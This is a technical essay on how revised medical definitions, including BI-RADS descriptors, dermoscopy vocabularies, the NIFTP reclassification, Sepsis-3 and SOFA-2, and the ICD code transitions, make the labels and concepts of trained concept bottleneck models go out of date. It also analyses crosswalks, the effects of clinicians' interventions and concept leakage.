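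For the solitary dilated duct, the finding stayed the same but its meaning for the patient changed. Radiologists used to put most of these ducts in category 4A, the lowest level of suspicion at which BI-RADS recommends a biopsy. Later studies suggested that cancer was unlikely when the woman had no symptoms and the image showed nothing else suspicious, and such a duct can now go into category 2 (benign). A duct seen on a woman's first examination, or one that accompanies symptoms or another suspicious finding, still needs more imaging and possibly a biopsy.

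The manual also widened the definition of cancer that practices use when they audit their own accuracy. The 2013 edition counted ductal carcinoma in situ, in which abnormal cells have not spread beyond the milk ducts, and any cancer that began in the breast. The new version adds the pleomorphic and florid forms of lobular carcinoma in situ. If a radiologist flags an abnormality and the biopsy finds one of these forms but no other cancer, the audit now counts a correct detection instead of a false alarm.

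Four of the nine terms that radiologists had in 2013 for typically benign calcifications have since changed in name or scope. The College lists no change to the names of the suspicious types, such as "fine pleomorphic", but it updated the cancer risks given for them.

There is less evidence for the added terms than for the established ones. For non-mass lesions on ultrasound, Minichetti and colleagues cite cancer rates from about 10% to 54%, which vary partly because studies define these lesions differently. They call for more research on how reproducible the new terms are and note that the manual's effect on practice is still unclear. Nobody appears to have counted the patients or stored labels that the revision affects.

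### Dermoscopy: two vocabularies in use

In dermoscopy, a new vocabulary arrived but the old one stayed in use. The older terms include those of the 7-point checklist, which Argenziano and colleagues published in 1998. It assigns points for seven named features of a pigmented skin lesion:

- two points each for an atypical pigment network, a blue-whitish veil and an atypical vascular pattern
- one point each for irregular streaks, irregular pigmentation, irregular dots or globules, and signs of regression

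Argenziano and colleagues developed the checklist of seven features from 342 lesions with a diagnosis confirmed by pathology. They gave two points to the features most strongly associated with melanoma, and a total of three or more points suggested melanoma. In 2011 Argenziano and other specialists lowered the threshold to one point, so a single feature was enough to justify removing the lesion. This caught more melanomas but also led to more false alarms. The seven features stayed the same, so a dataset's feature labels remained valid, but the conclusion drawn from them changed.

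Many of the older names are metaphors. "Veil", for example, does not tell a beginner exactly what to look for. A newer descriptive vocabulary builds each term from five basic elements: lines, dots, clods (larger solid shapes), circles and pseudopods (lines that end in a bulb). The doctor adds the colour and arrangement, and calls an area "structureless" if none of the elements dominates. A blue-whitish veil is called a blue structureless zone, and brown globules are called brown clods.

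The International Dermoscopy Society addressed the descriptive and metaphorical vocabularies at its third consensus conference, whose results were published in 2016. The organisers reviewed the literature, surveyed members and convened a panel of experts. Of the 857 members whose preferences the survey recorded, 23.5% mainly used the descriptive terms, 20.1% mainly used the metaphorical ones and 56.5% used both. The panel accepted both vocabularies, so no existing label officially became wrong. It also published a dictionary linking the two and discouraged inventing new metaphors. The panel sought a workable compromise between existing habits and did not test which vocabulary leads to better diagnoses.

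Some labels are hard to convert even with the dictionary. "Streaks" in the older vocabulary covers both radial lines and pseudopods, so converting that label requires another look at the image. Converting back to the older vocabulary can also be ambiguous, because a blue structureless zone can appear in a uniformly blue mole, which has no blue-whitish veil, as well as in a melanoma that has one.

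AI datasets reflect the same division. Derm7pt, which Kawahara and colleagues released, contains 1,011 cases labeled for the seven checklist features. The International Skin Imaging Collaboration's 2018 challenge also used older terms, including "streaks" and "globules". By contrast, Chanda and colleagues (2024) asked dermatologists to annotate 3,611 images of melanomas and moles with largely descriptive terms, such as "thick reticular or branched lines". A developer who combines these datasets must first reconcile their vocabularies, even though all the labels are in current use.

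### The thyroid tumour renamed NIFTP

Until 2016, pathologists classed the encapsulated follicular variant of papillary thyroid carcinoma as a cancer. A capsule or clear boundary separates this tumour from the surrounding thyroid. If the tumour had not broken through the boundary, pathologists diagnosed cancer entirely from the appearance of the cell nuclei, which experts often judged differently. The invasive and non-invasive forms together made up 10% to 20% of thyroid cancers diagnosed in Europe and North America. Most patients received the same treatment as for conventional papillary cancer, which could include removal of the whole thyroid and radioactive iodine.

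*The fascinating history of papillary thyroid carcinoma nuclei* traces doubts about this practice to the early 2000s. In 2006, for example, Liu and colleagues studied 78 follicular-variant tumours and found no recurrences among the encapsulated, non-invasive ones. The US National Cancer Institute held a meeting on overdiagnosis in 2012, and a follow-up statement proposed renaming slow-growing lesions that do not behave like cancer.

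*Nomenclature Revision for Encapsulated Follicular Variant of Papillary Thyroid Carcinoma* (Nikiforov, Seethala and colleagues, 2016) describes how a working group of the Endocrine Pathology Society then reviewed the thyroid tumour. The group included 24 thyroid pathologists from seven countries, two endocrinologists, a surgeon, a psychiatrist and a patient advocate. Thirteen institutions contributed 268 tumours. Of these, 138 appeared non-invasive, and their patients had received no radioactive iodine and been followed for at least 10 years. The other 130 were invasive, and their patients had been followed for at least one year.

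The pathologists first diagnosed the tumours independently from digital slides, without knowing the patients' outcomes. For 105 of the 138 apparently non-invasive tumours, at least half of the pathologists diagnosed the encapsulated follicular variant. The group then agreed on common criteria during eight weeks of teleconferences and reviewed the 30 most disputed cases again. It excluded 28 of these because 14 lacked the required nuclear features, 6 showed invasion and 8 had the wrong growth pattern. Removing one duplicate left 109 non-invasive tumours. A similar review of the invasive tumours left 101.

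All 109 patients with non-invasive tumours were alive with no sign of disease after 10 to 26 years (median 13). Surgeons had removed only one lobe of the thyroid in 67 of them. Of the 101 patients with invasive tumours, 12 had an adverse outcome within 1 to 18 years. Five of those 12 developed distant metastases, and two died of the disease.

On this evidence, the group dropped the word "carcinoma" and chose the name "noninvasive follicular thyroid neoplasm with papillary-like nuclear features", or NIFTP. The diagnosis requires all of the following:

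- a capsule or clear boundary, with no invasion of the capsule or blood vessels
- growth in follicles (small rounded sacs), with less than 1% papillae (finger-like projections), less than 30% solid or similar growth and no psammoma bodies (tiny calcium deposits)
- a nuclear score of 2 or 3, with one point each for abnormal size or shape, an irregular nuclear membrane and cleared chromatin, which makes the nucleus look pale
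- no dead tumour tissue and fewer than three dividing cells in ten high-power microscope fields

The pathologists also tested the nuclear score on 26 new tumours. Their classifications were correct 94.3% of the time when checked against genetic tests. The new rule changed the name and also specified how to count a feature that pathologists had previously judged by eye.

None of the 109 patients had a recurrence, which is reassuring but statistically compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. The study may also have missed some bad outcomes, because its entry requirements excluded patients who died within 10 years or received radioactive iodine for a recurrence. Nikiforov and colleagues found further support for a low risk in earlier reports, in which only 2 of 352 well-documented non-invasive tumours had recurred. Jug and Jiang (2017), in *Noninvasive Follicular Thyroid Neoplasm with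 Papillary-Like Nuclear Features*, later described a few possible cases of spread to lymph nodes. In one case from their own hospital, a full examination of the thyroid found no other cancer that could explain the spread.

Nikiforov and colleagues estimated that the change would affect more than 45,000 patients a year worldwide. Some later accounts misstate the size of the original study. Jug and Jiang give 109 non-invasive cases in one passage and 101 in another, while *Noninvasive Encapsulated Follicular Variant of Papillary Thyroid Cancer* gives 103.

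The World Health Organization's 2022 classification places NIFTP among low-risk tumours, a group between benign tumours and cancers. *Synchronous Differentiated Thyroid Carcinoma in Non-Invasive Follicular Thyroid Neoplasm* (Dobrinja, Mastronardi and colleagues, 2026) cites a meta-analysis of 50 studies, covering more than 100,000 papillary carcinomas, that found a pooled NIFTP incidence of 6.0%, with 9.6% in Europe and 2.1% in Asia. Reclassifying NIFTP could therefore make several times as many cancer labels obsolete in a European dataset as in an Asian one.

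The renaming also changed the apparent accuracy of unchanged tests. Before surgery, pathologists sort needle biopsies into categories, each with a published risk of cancer. Jug and Jiang report that once NIFTP no longer counted as cancer, the risk in the category "suspicious for malignancy" fell by 41.5% at one institution and by 17.6% to 23.4% in a larger study. Researchers at another centre estimated that the share of a genetic test's positive results that turned out to be cancer would drop from 50% to 34%.

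The new name did not appear in all medical records. Dobrinja and colleagues studied 1,185 patients whose tumours met the NIFTP criteria and who had surgery at 22 centres between 2017 and 2023, after the renaming. For 491 of them (41%), the stored pathology report did not mention NIFTP. It gave the original diagnosis, most often follicular-variant papillary carcinoma, and a second pathologist made the NIFTP diagnosis on review. A developer who extracted diagnoses from the reports would have labelled these patients as having cancer.

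### Sepsis: 1991, 2001 and 2016

Sepsis has no single confirmatory test, so a diagnosis depends more directly on the definition than in the thyroid case. *The Third International Consensus Definitions for Sepsis and Septic Shock (Sepsis-3)* (Singer, Deutschman and colleagues, 2016) describes three successive definitions.

| Year | Sepsis | Septic shock |
|---|---|---|
| 1991 | Infection plus at least two of four signs of inflammation | Low blood pressure that persists despite adequate fluids |
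| 2001 | The same idea, with a longer list of possible signs | Acute failure of the circulation |
| 2016 | Suspected or confirmed infection plus a rise of at least two points in an organ-failure score | Sepsis that, despite adequate fluids, requires drugs to maintain blood pressure and raises blood lactate above 2 mmol/L |

The four signs in the 1991 definition are the systemic inflammatory response syndrome (SIRS) criteria: a temperature above 38°C or below 36°C, a heart rate above 90 beats a minute, fast breathing or low carbon dioxide in the blood, and an abnormal white blood cell count. Sepsis with organ dysfunction was called "severe sepsis". A task force in 2001 recognised problems with this scheme but lacked the evidence to replace it.

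A European and an American intensive care society convened the task force behind the 2016 definition of sepsis, known as Sepsis-3. Its 19 specialists met four times between January 2014 and January 2015, voted on disputed points and analysed hospital records. Sepsis-3 defines sepsis as life-threatening organ dysfunction caused by a dysregulated response to infection. In practice, doctors identify it using the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA), which scores each of six organ systems from zero to four. Thirty-one medical societies endorsed the new definition.

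The main evidence came from 148,907 patients with suspected infection at 12 hospitals in Pennsylvania. The task force tested how well each score separated patients who died from those who survived, on a scale where 0.5 again means no better than guessing. In intensive care, SOFA scored 0.74 and the SIRS criteria 0.64. Outside intensive care, the scores were much closer, at 0.79 and 0.76. The researchers also checked candidate criteria in four other datasets with more than 700,000 patients.

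Some choices still depended on judgement. Only 11 of 17 voting members agreed that raised lactate reflects cell dysfunction in sepsis, and 13 of 18 approved the final criteria for septic shock. Definitions also serve purposes other than predicting death. Giacobbe, Signori and colleagues (2021), in *Early Detection of Sepsis With Machine Learning Techniques*, point out that predicting mortality better does not show when it is best to treat. A doctor may suspect sepsis and want to give antibiotics before any organ has begun to fail.

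The 2016 change removed some patients from the sepsis category and added others. Under the old definition, many people with an infection, a fever and a fast heartbeat had sepsis even if their organs were working normally, and they no longer qualify. The old definition also excluded one in eight patients with an infection and new organ failure in Australian and New Zealand intensive care units, because they had shown fewer than two SIRS signs. Singer and colleagues do not report how many patients changed category in total.

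The task force also dropped the term "severe sepsis" as redundant, because the new definition of sepsis already requires organ dysfunction, and recommended recording the new "sepsis" under the existing billing code for severe sepsis. "Sepsis" therefore covers a broader group of patients in records that use the 1991 definition than in those that use the 2016 one.

Researchers continued to use older definitions of sepsis. The review by Giacobbe and colleagues lists 43 studies of machine-learning models for sepsis. Eleven based their labels on the SIRS criteria, often together with billing codes, and only seven used the 2016 definition for at least one outcome. Others used the 2001 definition, billing codes alone, definitions for children or a doctor's judgement.

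Hospitals and public health agencies can also use different definitions at the same time. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention funded a definition for tracking sepsis in hospital records, the Adult Sepsis Event. It requires at least four days of antibiotics (with exceptions for patients who die or leave hospital earlier) and a larger change in organ function than the 2016 definition. In *Evaluating the impact of common clinical confounders on performance* (2025), Chaganti, Singh and colleagues applied both definitions to the records of 96,992 emergency patients. Of the 10,175 who had sepsis under the 2016 definition, 5,308 (52.2%) also met the Adult Sepsis Event definition.

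Patients who met only the 2016 definition more often had chronic kidney or liver disease or a clotting disorder. These conditions can raise the SOFA score without an infection, especially if researchers don't know the patient's usual score and assume it is zero. The comparison is imperfect because the dataset lacked the data needed to score the nervous system. Still, it shows that the choice between two current definitions can change about half of the positive labels in a dataset.

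### The 2025 update of the SOFA score

In 2016 Singer and colleagues called for a SOFA score with better variables, cut-offs and weights. Ranzani, Singer and colleagues published one, SOFA-2, in October 2025, after analysing more than three million intensive care admissions in nine countries. SOFA-2 keeps the six organ systems and scores each from zero to four points as before, but it accounts for newer treatments and changes several cut-offs.

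| Points | Oxygen ratio, original SOFA | Oxygen ratio, SOFA-2 | Platelets, original SOFA | Platelets, SOFA-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 400 | 300 or below | Below 150 | 150 or below |
| 2 | Below 300 | 225 or below | Below 100 | 100 or below |
| 3 | Below 200, with breathing support | 150 or below, with advanced breathing support | Below 50 | 80 or below |
| 4 | Below 100, with breathing support | 75 or below, with advanced support | Below 20 | 50 or below |

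The oxygen ratio is the oxygen pressure in the blood divided by the share of oxygen in the air the patient breathes, so a lower value means worse lung function. Platelet counts are in thousands per microlitre.

SOFA-2 requires worse lung function than the original SOFA for the same number of points, but a smaller drop in platelets for three or four points. Suppose a patient with an infection has an oxygen ratio of 280 and no other organ problem, now or before the infection. The original SOFA gives this patient two points, enough to meet the 2016 definition of sepsis, but SOFA-2 gives only one. If a hospital switched to SOFA-2 and kept the two-point rule, the patient would no longer be diagnosed with sepsis, even though the measurement and the wording of the rule had not changed.

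### Kinds of revision

These cases include seven kinds of revision, which differ in what happens to the patients or images in each category.

| Kind | What changes | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Renaming | The word changes, but the same cases belong to the category | "Milk of calcium" became "layering" |
| Moved threshold | The measurement stays the same, but the cut-off changes | The oxygen ratio that earns two SOFA points; the score that suggests melanoma on the 7-point checklist |
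| Split | One category becomes two or more | Some "oval" masses became "lobulated"; non-invasive thyroid tumours separated from invasive ones |
| Merger | Two or more categories become one | "Dystrophic" calcifications joined "coarse" ones |
| Addition | The vocabulary gains a category for something it did not name before | Echogenic rind on ultrasound |
| Removal | A category ends without a single replacement | "Developing asymmetry" on mammograms; "focus" on MRI |
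| Changed rule | The same findings lead to a different conclusion | A solitary dilated duct can now count as benign; the test for sepsis changed from signs of inflammation to organ dysfunction |

The official description of a revision can suggest the wrong kind of change. Nikiforov and colleagues called their work a revision of nomenclature, but it also split one category and changed the rule for what counts as cancer. The BI-RADS manual removed the term "microlobulated", but this in effect merged it with "indistinct", because those masses still need a margin label. A revision can also combine several kinds of change. Sepsis-3 changed the rule for sepsis, removed the category "severe sepsis" and added a lactate requirement to septic shock.

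The kind of revision determines whether old labels are still usable. After a renaming or a merger, a developer can convert them with a lookup table. If a threshold changed, the developer can recalculate them as long as the dataset contains the original measurements. Someone usually has to review the cases again after a split, and also after a new finding is added, because nobody was recording that finding before.

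These examples cannot show how often definitions change, because they include only definitions that were revised. There appears to be no measured rate of revision for individual medical findings. The closest figure comes from 2001, when Shekelle and colleagues examined 17 US clinical practice guidelines and estimated that half were out of date after 5.8 years. Those guidelines mostly covered treatment, however, and a guideline can become outdated without any change to the definition of a finding or disease.

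Successive versions of BI-RADS came out 2, 3, 5, 10 and 12 years apart, which shows how often the vocabulary was revised but not how often individual terms changed. The intervals may become shorter again. Newell told Hudnall that the electronic edition allows rapid revisions and that the committee would probably want to add material within a year or two.

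## What a revision does to a trained concept model

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) already in use does not change when a committee revises a definition. Its concept predictor and label head still produce the same outputs for the same image, but those outputs may no longer match the findings clinicians now name or the diseases they now diagnose. How much this matters depends on the kind of revision and on whether anyone corrects the model's concepts.

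### Definition-level shift

*A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (Butler, Riley and colleagues, 2026) sorts changes in medical data by their source. In a population-level shift, the patients differ. For example, a model developed on hospital admissions may give wrong risks in general practice, where people are usually at an earlier stage of disease. In an observation-level shift, staff or equipment record the same patients differently, as when self-reported body weights replace measured ones. In a definition-level shift, the meaning of the recorded data changes. Until April 2020 the international classification of diseases had no code for COVID-19, so hospitals recorded early cases as pneumonia or acute respiratory distress syndrome. The same illness therefore has different labels before and after that date.

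Each source of change needs its own remedy. If a hospital has a larger share of elderly patients than the training data, a developer can give more weight to elderly patients' training records, because their labels are still correct. Butler and colleagues describe a fictional sepsis model that failed at a second hospital because the monitors there produced different readings. Reweighting did not help, and the solution was to calibrate the measurements. Neither remedy works after a definition-level shift, because the measurements are fine but the labels are out of date, so someone has to convert the labels or assign new ones.

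Machine-learning researchers more often classify shifts by their mathematical form. A covariate shift changes the inputs but not the correct answer for any given input, while a "concept shift" changes the correct answers for the same inputs. "Concept" here means the relation between input and answer, not a named finding. A revised definition usually causes a concept shift, since the images look the same as before. Software that only checks whether new images resemble the training images would therefore not detect the change.

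No concept predictor can be fully accurate under both the old and the new definition. If a revision changes the correct yes-or-no label for 20% of images, any answer on those images is wrong under one of the definitions, so the predictor's error rates under the two definitions must add up to at least 20%. A predictor that applied the old definition perfectly would mislabel 20% of images under the new one.

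The same problem appears in a formula from *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues, 2026). The formula gives an upper limit on the error of a concept detector trained on one dataset and used on another. It includes a term for how different the two sets of images look and another for the combined error of the best single detector on both sets. Schmalwasser and colleagues treat the second term as negligible because they assume that the concept means the same in both sets. A revision breaks that assumption, and collecting more images with the old labels cannot restore it.

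### Which stage breaks

The seven kinds of revision affect the two stages of a CBM differently.

| Revision | Concept predictor | Label head | Can a crosswalk repair it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renaming | Correct, but displays the old name | Correct | Yes |
| Moved threshold | Applies the old cut-off | Has weights fitted to the old cut-off | Only if the data include the measurement |
| Split | Cannot tell the new categories apart | Gives them the same risk | No |
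| Merger | Reports a distinction that doctors have dropped | Expects separate inputs | Yes for hard labels, only roughly for probabilities |
| Addition | Has no output for the new finding | Has no input for it | No |
| Removal | Still reports the old finding | Still uses it | It can drop the label, but the head needs refitting |
| Changed rule | Usually still correct | Applies the old rule | Yes, if the new rule uses only recorded findings |

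A revised threshold is easy to handle if the model predicts the underlying measurement. Suppose dermatologists raised the cut-off between a macule and a patch from 1 cm to 1.5 cm. A model that estimates the lesion's diameter would need only the new cut-off. If the model instead outputs a probability of "patch", a score of 0.8 reflects its confidence that the lesion exceeds 1 cm, not the lesion's size. Raising the score required for "patch" would not reproduce the new definition, because a blurred 3 cm lesion could score lower than a sharp 1.2 cm one.

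When a revision removes a concept, the developer has to refit the label head without that input. Setting the concept to zero is not enough, because the head treats zero as "absent", which is itself evidence for or against a disease.

A changed rule can be the easiest revision to handle, depending on how the developer trained the model. With independent training, a developer who has the experts' concept labels and the new diagnoses can retrain the label head without the images. With sequential training, the developer also needs the concept predictor's output for each image. With joint training, the concept predictor may need retraining too, because the old diagnoses helped shape it. The new rule may also depend on information the model never receives. For example, a solitary dilated duct on a mammogram can now count as benign only if the woman has no symptoms, and the image does not show whether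 she has any.

Editing the label head by hand can make correcting concepts less effective. Skirzyński and colleagues tested this with a CBM that sorted pictures of fictional robots into two types by their body parts. They barred the head from counting knees as evidence against one type. A practitioner might plausibly choose this restriction, but it contradicted the true rule. Accuracy in training fell only from 93.0% to 91.5%, so the edit would have passed an ordinary check. But correcting every concept then improved the model by only 1 to 2 percentage points, compared with about 8 without the restriction.

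The robot experiment also shows what happens when the concept list lacks a finding. The robots' feet came in ten shapes, but the training pictures and concept list covered only six. The other four appeared on 40% of the test robots. Even after a simulated user had corrected every concept, the CBM classified only 77% of those robots correctly, compared with 92% of the rest, because the user had no concept through which to enter the missing information. When the list instead recorded whether feet were pointed or flat, the broader distinction used in the true rule, the CBM correctly classified 91% of the robots with the four new shapes and 93% of the rest.

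The match with medical revisions is imperfect because the missing foot shapes were new to the model, whereas a newly named finding, such as the echogenic rind that BI-RADS added for ultrasound, was already visible in old images. The robot example is closer to a case where both the disease's appearance and the vocabulary have changed.

### A worked split

Suppose radiologists have used one descriptor for 300 lesions, 42 of which (14%) turned out to be cancer. A revision then splits the descriptor into categories A and B. Category A covers 200 lesions, including 2 cancers (1%), and category B covers the other 100, including 40 cancers (40%). BI-RADS made a split of this kind when some "oval" masses became "lobulated", although the difference in risk there is much smaller.

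A CBM with hard concepts records only that the old descriptor is present. Unless another concept separates the two groups, its label head gives all 300 lesions a risk of 14%. That is the correct average, but the risk is 40% for lesions in category B and 1% for the rest. If doctors biopsied every lesion with a risk above 5%, they would biopsy all 300. With the new categories, they would biopsy only the 100 lesions in category B and still find 40 of the 42 cancers.

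The stored labels cannot separate the categories, whichever crosswalk the developer chooses:

- Moving all 300 lesions to A, the larger category, puts 40 of the 42 cancers in the wrong one.
- Assigning lesions at random, two to A for each one to B, gives both categories a cancer rate of about 14%, so a retrained model would learn no difference between them.
- Labelling each lesion as two-thirds A and one-third B leads back to the original risk, since ⅔ × 1% + ⅓ × 40% = 14%.

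Someone therefore has to label images under the revised definitions, but these can be new images instead of the old ones. *Continual Learning with Evolving Class Ontologies* (2022) compared relabelling old images with labelling new ones after a category had split, and found that labelling new images gave much better results. Adding them to the old images leaves a dataset with both old and new labels, which makes training harder. *CLEO* (2024), a study of the same problem, gives the example of an image dataset that grew from 66 categories to 124, with "billboard" split into several kinds of sign.

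Neither study used medical images, and old medical images may be harder to replace because rare findings accumulate slowly and outcomes can take years to establish. The NIFTP study, for example, needed ten years of follow-up.

### A worked merger

If the committee merges two findings, the new finding is present in every case where either of the old ones was. A developer who has hard labels for the old findings can therefore compute the new label exactly for every stored case.

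When a revision merges two findings into one, the model's probabilities for the old findings do not determine the probability of the merged finding. For example, a model might give an image a probability of 0.3 for one old finding and 0.4 for the other. If the less likely finding occurs only together with the more likely one, the merged probability is 0.4. If the two never occur together, it is 0.7. If they are independent, it is 1 − 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.58. With a cut-off of 0.5, the merged finding could therefore count as either present or absent. Applying the cut-off to each old finding before merging them does not solve the problem, because both would count as absent even if the merged probability was 0.7.

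A developer who still has the training data can avoid this by merging the hard labels and training a new output on them, but a hospital that has only the finished model cannot. The hospital's users may also be unable to correct some of the model's concept values. If an old label head gives different weights to the two kinds of calcification that BI-RADS merged into "coarse", a user who sees a coarse calcification has no correct value to enter.

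### How crosswalks perform on real codes

Diagnosis codes provide a large real example of a crosswalk. In October 2015, US health care replaced ICD-9-CM, which had almost 14,000 codes, with ICD-10-CM, which had about 69,000. In *Transition to international classification of disease version 10, clinical modification*, Caskey, Abutahoun and colleagues (2018) sorted the old codes that internal medicine specialists had used for patients in Illinois.

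| Relation between old and new codes | Share of old codes |
|---|---|
| Exact equivalent | 34% |
| One old code became several | 26% |
| Several old codes became one | 12% |
| Tangled links in both directions | 25% |
| No equivalent | 2% |

Only the exact equivalents and the mergers, 46% of the codes, convert without a further decision. Four doctors then examined 295 codes, mostly common ones with tangled links. They judged that 43% lost clinical detail, had no clear choice of new code or changed meaning. For example, "pain in joint involving multiple sites" became "pain in unspecified joint". The sample deliberately included difficult codes, so the 43% does not apply to the whole system. Building a crosswalk is another expert labelling task, and the doctors' first judgements had a kappa of only 0.55, which rose to 0.89 after discussion.

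Changes in coding can also look like changes in health. *A narrative review of the impact of the transition to ICD-10* describes a study of US hospital patients in which the recorded frequency of some diseases changed abruptly when the new codes took effect. The changes ranged from a fall of 8.9% for irregular heartbeat to a rise of 10.9% for psychosis.

Even after a successful conversion, the old weights may no longer fit the data. In *Assessing the impact of transitioning to 11th revision of the International Classification*, Nikiema, Thiam and colleagues (2024) converted records from a Boston hospital to the newest codes, ICD-11, and recalculated the Charlson index, which gives patients points for various illnesses to predict outcomes such as death. The same patients' average score rose from 1.78 to 1.92 for records originally coded in ICD-10-CM and from 1.37 to 1.63 for those originally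 coded in ICD-9-CM.

Nikiema and colleagues also fitted new weights for each illness under the old and new codes, much as a developer would refit a label head. The rank correlation between the two sets of weights was only 0.31 for the Charlson index and −0.11 for a similar index, and neither figure was statistically significant. The low correlations may be partly due to the method, which divided every weight by the smallest one and rounded the result, so a small change in that weight could alter all the others. The results still suggest that converting the concept labels without refitting the label head is risky.

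### A correct intervention that makes the prediction worse

A revision can also turn a user's correct intervention into an error. Suppose a model's prediction of a disease depends on one hard concept, and the concept predictor applies the old definition perfectly. Of 1,000 patients, 300 have the finding under the old definition, and 90 of those have the disease. Of the other 700, 14 do. The label head therefore learns a risk of 30% for "present" and 2% for "absent".

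The committee then narrows the definition. Only 100 patients still meet it, including 60 with the disease. The other 200, of whom 30 have the disease, move from "present" to "absent". The next table shows what happens if a clinician applies the new definition to every patient while the label head stays the same.

| Patients | Number | Actual rate of disease | Model's risk before correction | Model's risk after correction |
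|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present under both definitions | 100 | 60% | 30% | 30% |
| Moved from present to absent | 200 | 15% | 30% | 2% |
| Absent under both definitions | 700 | 2% | 2% | 2% |

For a patient who moved, the clinician correctly enters "absent", and the model returns a risk of 2%, although the rate in that group is 15%. If doctors investigated every patient with a risk above 10%, the correction would lead them to skip these 200 patients and miss the 30 who have the disease. The model's risks add up to 104 expected cases without corrections, which matches the true number, but to 48 when every concept is corrected.

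Refitting the label head corrects the predicted total. The model would then predict a risk of 60% for patients marked "present" and 4.9% (44 cases among 900 patients) for those marked "absent". It would still underestimate the risk for the reclassified patients, because the new definition groups them with 700 people at much lower risk. The model would need a second concept to tell the two groups apart.

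Koh and colleagues note that interventions are valid only if the model's concepts match the true ones, and suggest estimating how well they match from the model's concept accuracy on cases held back from training. In this example, the model would score 100% on a test set with the old labels but 80% on the same patients with new labels, because 200 of the 1,000 changed category. The check therefore detects the problem only if someone has relabelled the test cases.

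The revision also makes such corrections more likely. The model displays "present" for 300 patients, and 200 of those labels now look wrong to a clinician who follows the new definition.

### Leakage

The examples so far use hard concepts. With soft concepts, leakage can keep the diagnosis accurate even after the displayed concept is out of date.

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, define leakage using mutual information, I, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. For each concept, they compare what the model's score ĉ reveals about the diagnosis y with what the expert's label c reveals:

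leakage = max(0, [I(ĉ, y) − I(c, y)] / H(y))

H(y) is the total uncertainty about the diagnosis. The result is zero if the score gives no more information about the diagnosis than the expert's label does, and it approaches 1 as the score gives more. A similar formula measures how much information one concept's score gives about the other concepts.

In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) show how this extra information gets into the scores. They trained a model to recognise two concepts, "is a four" and "is a five", on handwritten digits that included no fours or fives. A label head then had to tell odd digits from even ones using only the two scores. Both concepts were always absent, so the label head should have been right 50% of the time, but it reached 69%. A soft score depends on how close an image is to the concept's boundary,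 so it varies between images even when the concept is absent from all of them. Different digits tend to get different scores, and the label head could use those differences. The concept stage was trained before the label head, so leakage does not require joint training.

The split shows how leakage can hide an outdated concept. Suppose the model uses soft scores and gives the old descriptor about 0.7 for the 200 lesions in category A and 0.95 for the 100 in category B, which look more typical. During training, the label head could learn to map 0.7 to a risk near 1% and 0.95 to a risk near 40%. Its diagnoses would then be as good as if it used the new categories, but the screen would show "present" under the old name for all 300 lesions. If a clinician confirmed the finding in a category A lesion, the score would change from 0.7 to 1, and the predicted risk would rise to 40% or more.

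A second experiment by Mahinpei and colleagues is close to this situation. Three independent yes-or-no concepts determined a label, but the model had outputs for only two of them. A network given the true hard values of those two scored 0.875, where 0.5 again means guessing. The jointly trained CBM reached 0.999 because its two soft scores also carried information about the missing concept. A developer who looked only at diagnostic accuracy would have no reason to suspect that a concept was missing.

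Skirzyński and colleagues found that merely confirming a model's concepts can reduce its accuracy. They trained models on the robots using concepts that software had chosen or labelled, then rounded each soft score to present or absent. This changed none of the models' findings, but accuracy fell about as much as when they entered the true values. The models had been relying on information in the soft scores that rounding removed.

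Ordinary tests may not reveal leakage in a model. Parisini and colleagues compared two concept bottleneck models on an artificial dataset. Both identified more than 99% of the concepts and about 99% of the labels correctly. When the researchers replaced the predicted concepts with the true ones, one model did as well as a head trained on the true concepts, and the other was 30 percentage points less accurate. Across several datasets, models with more leakage tended to lose more accuracy in this test, though the correlation was weaker on images of skin lesions (0.49) than on bird photographs (0.72).

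A concept model can be accurate even when its concepts are meaningless. Schmalwasser and colleagues studied post-hoc CBMs, which add a concept layer to an already trained network. They replaced the concepts with random combinations of the network's internal values and still got competitive accuracy. With enough random combinations, the label head can recover the original values and use them as if the concept layer were not there. High accuracy therefore does not show that the displayed concepts are current.

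Developers can test for leakage. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) retrained models after shuffling the concept labels among the images so they no longer matched. A model that depends on the meaning of its concepts should then do no better than guessing, which is 10% accuracy on a task with ten categories. One existing design, which produces concept labels without human help, leaked strongly.

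Hard concepts remove much of the leakage but perhaps not all of it. In *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022), soft scores gave high accuracy even on some datasets whose concepts carried no information about the answer. Hard values lowered accuracy on those datasets to about 50%. Parisini and colleagues treat independently trained models with hard concepts as free of leakage by definition. Mahinpei and colleagues are more cautious, because they found that even a modest number of random yes-or-no concepts can together carry more information about an image than expected.

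Some leakage may be worth keeping. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that real concept lists are nearly always incomplete and that a model without leakage is less accurate as a result. On a bird task with only 22 concepts, a model with 500 extra unnamed values was right 73.3% of the time, compared with 47.6% for a model without leakage. The two recognised the named concepts about equally well. The leaky model also responded well to corrections, because its training penalised wrong answers when it received the true concept values.

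That penalty protects against only part of the problem. It teaches the label head to respond to concept values as the training labels define them, so a clinician who enters values under a new definition still gets the mismatch described above. Extra information also doesn't guarantee that a model can make up for a missing concept. In the robot experiment, Skirzyński and colleagues tested three designs that pass information beyond the named concepts, and none did better than an ordinary network. One design encoded the shape of the unfamiliar feet, but in a form that its label head had never learned to use. A separate program trained on those robots could recover the shape with 99% accuracy, while one trained only on familiar feet reached between 30% and 90%.

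### Comparison with an ordinary network

An ordinary network also goes out of date when medicine redefines a disease. One trained on thyroid tumours diagnosed before 2016 learned to classify NIFTP as cancer, as a CBM's label head would have.

If only the findings change, the ordinary network is unaffected, because its images and diagnosis stay the same and it has no concept layer to go out of date. A CBM's diagnosis is also unaffected as long as nobody edits the concepts. The revision matters when people read or correct those concepts.

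The ordinary network can also have an advantage before the revision. In the worked split, its training data include the outcome for each of the 300 lesions. If the difference between categories A and B is visible, the network could learn to give them different risks before radiologists name them. A CBM with hard concepts cannot do this, because its label head never receives the distinction. Koh and colleagues found that the bottleneck caused little or no loss of accuracy on knee X-rays, but in that task radiologists already used the listed findings to assign the grade. The loss is likely to be larger where the vocabulary omits something important, which is often why a committee revises it.

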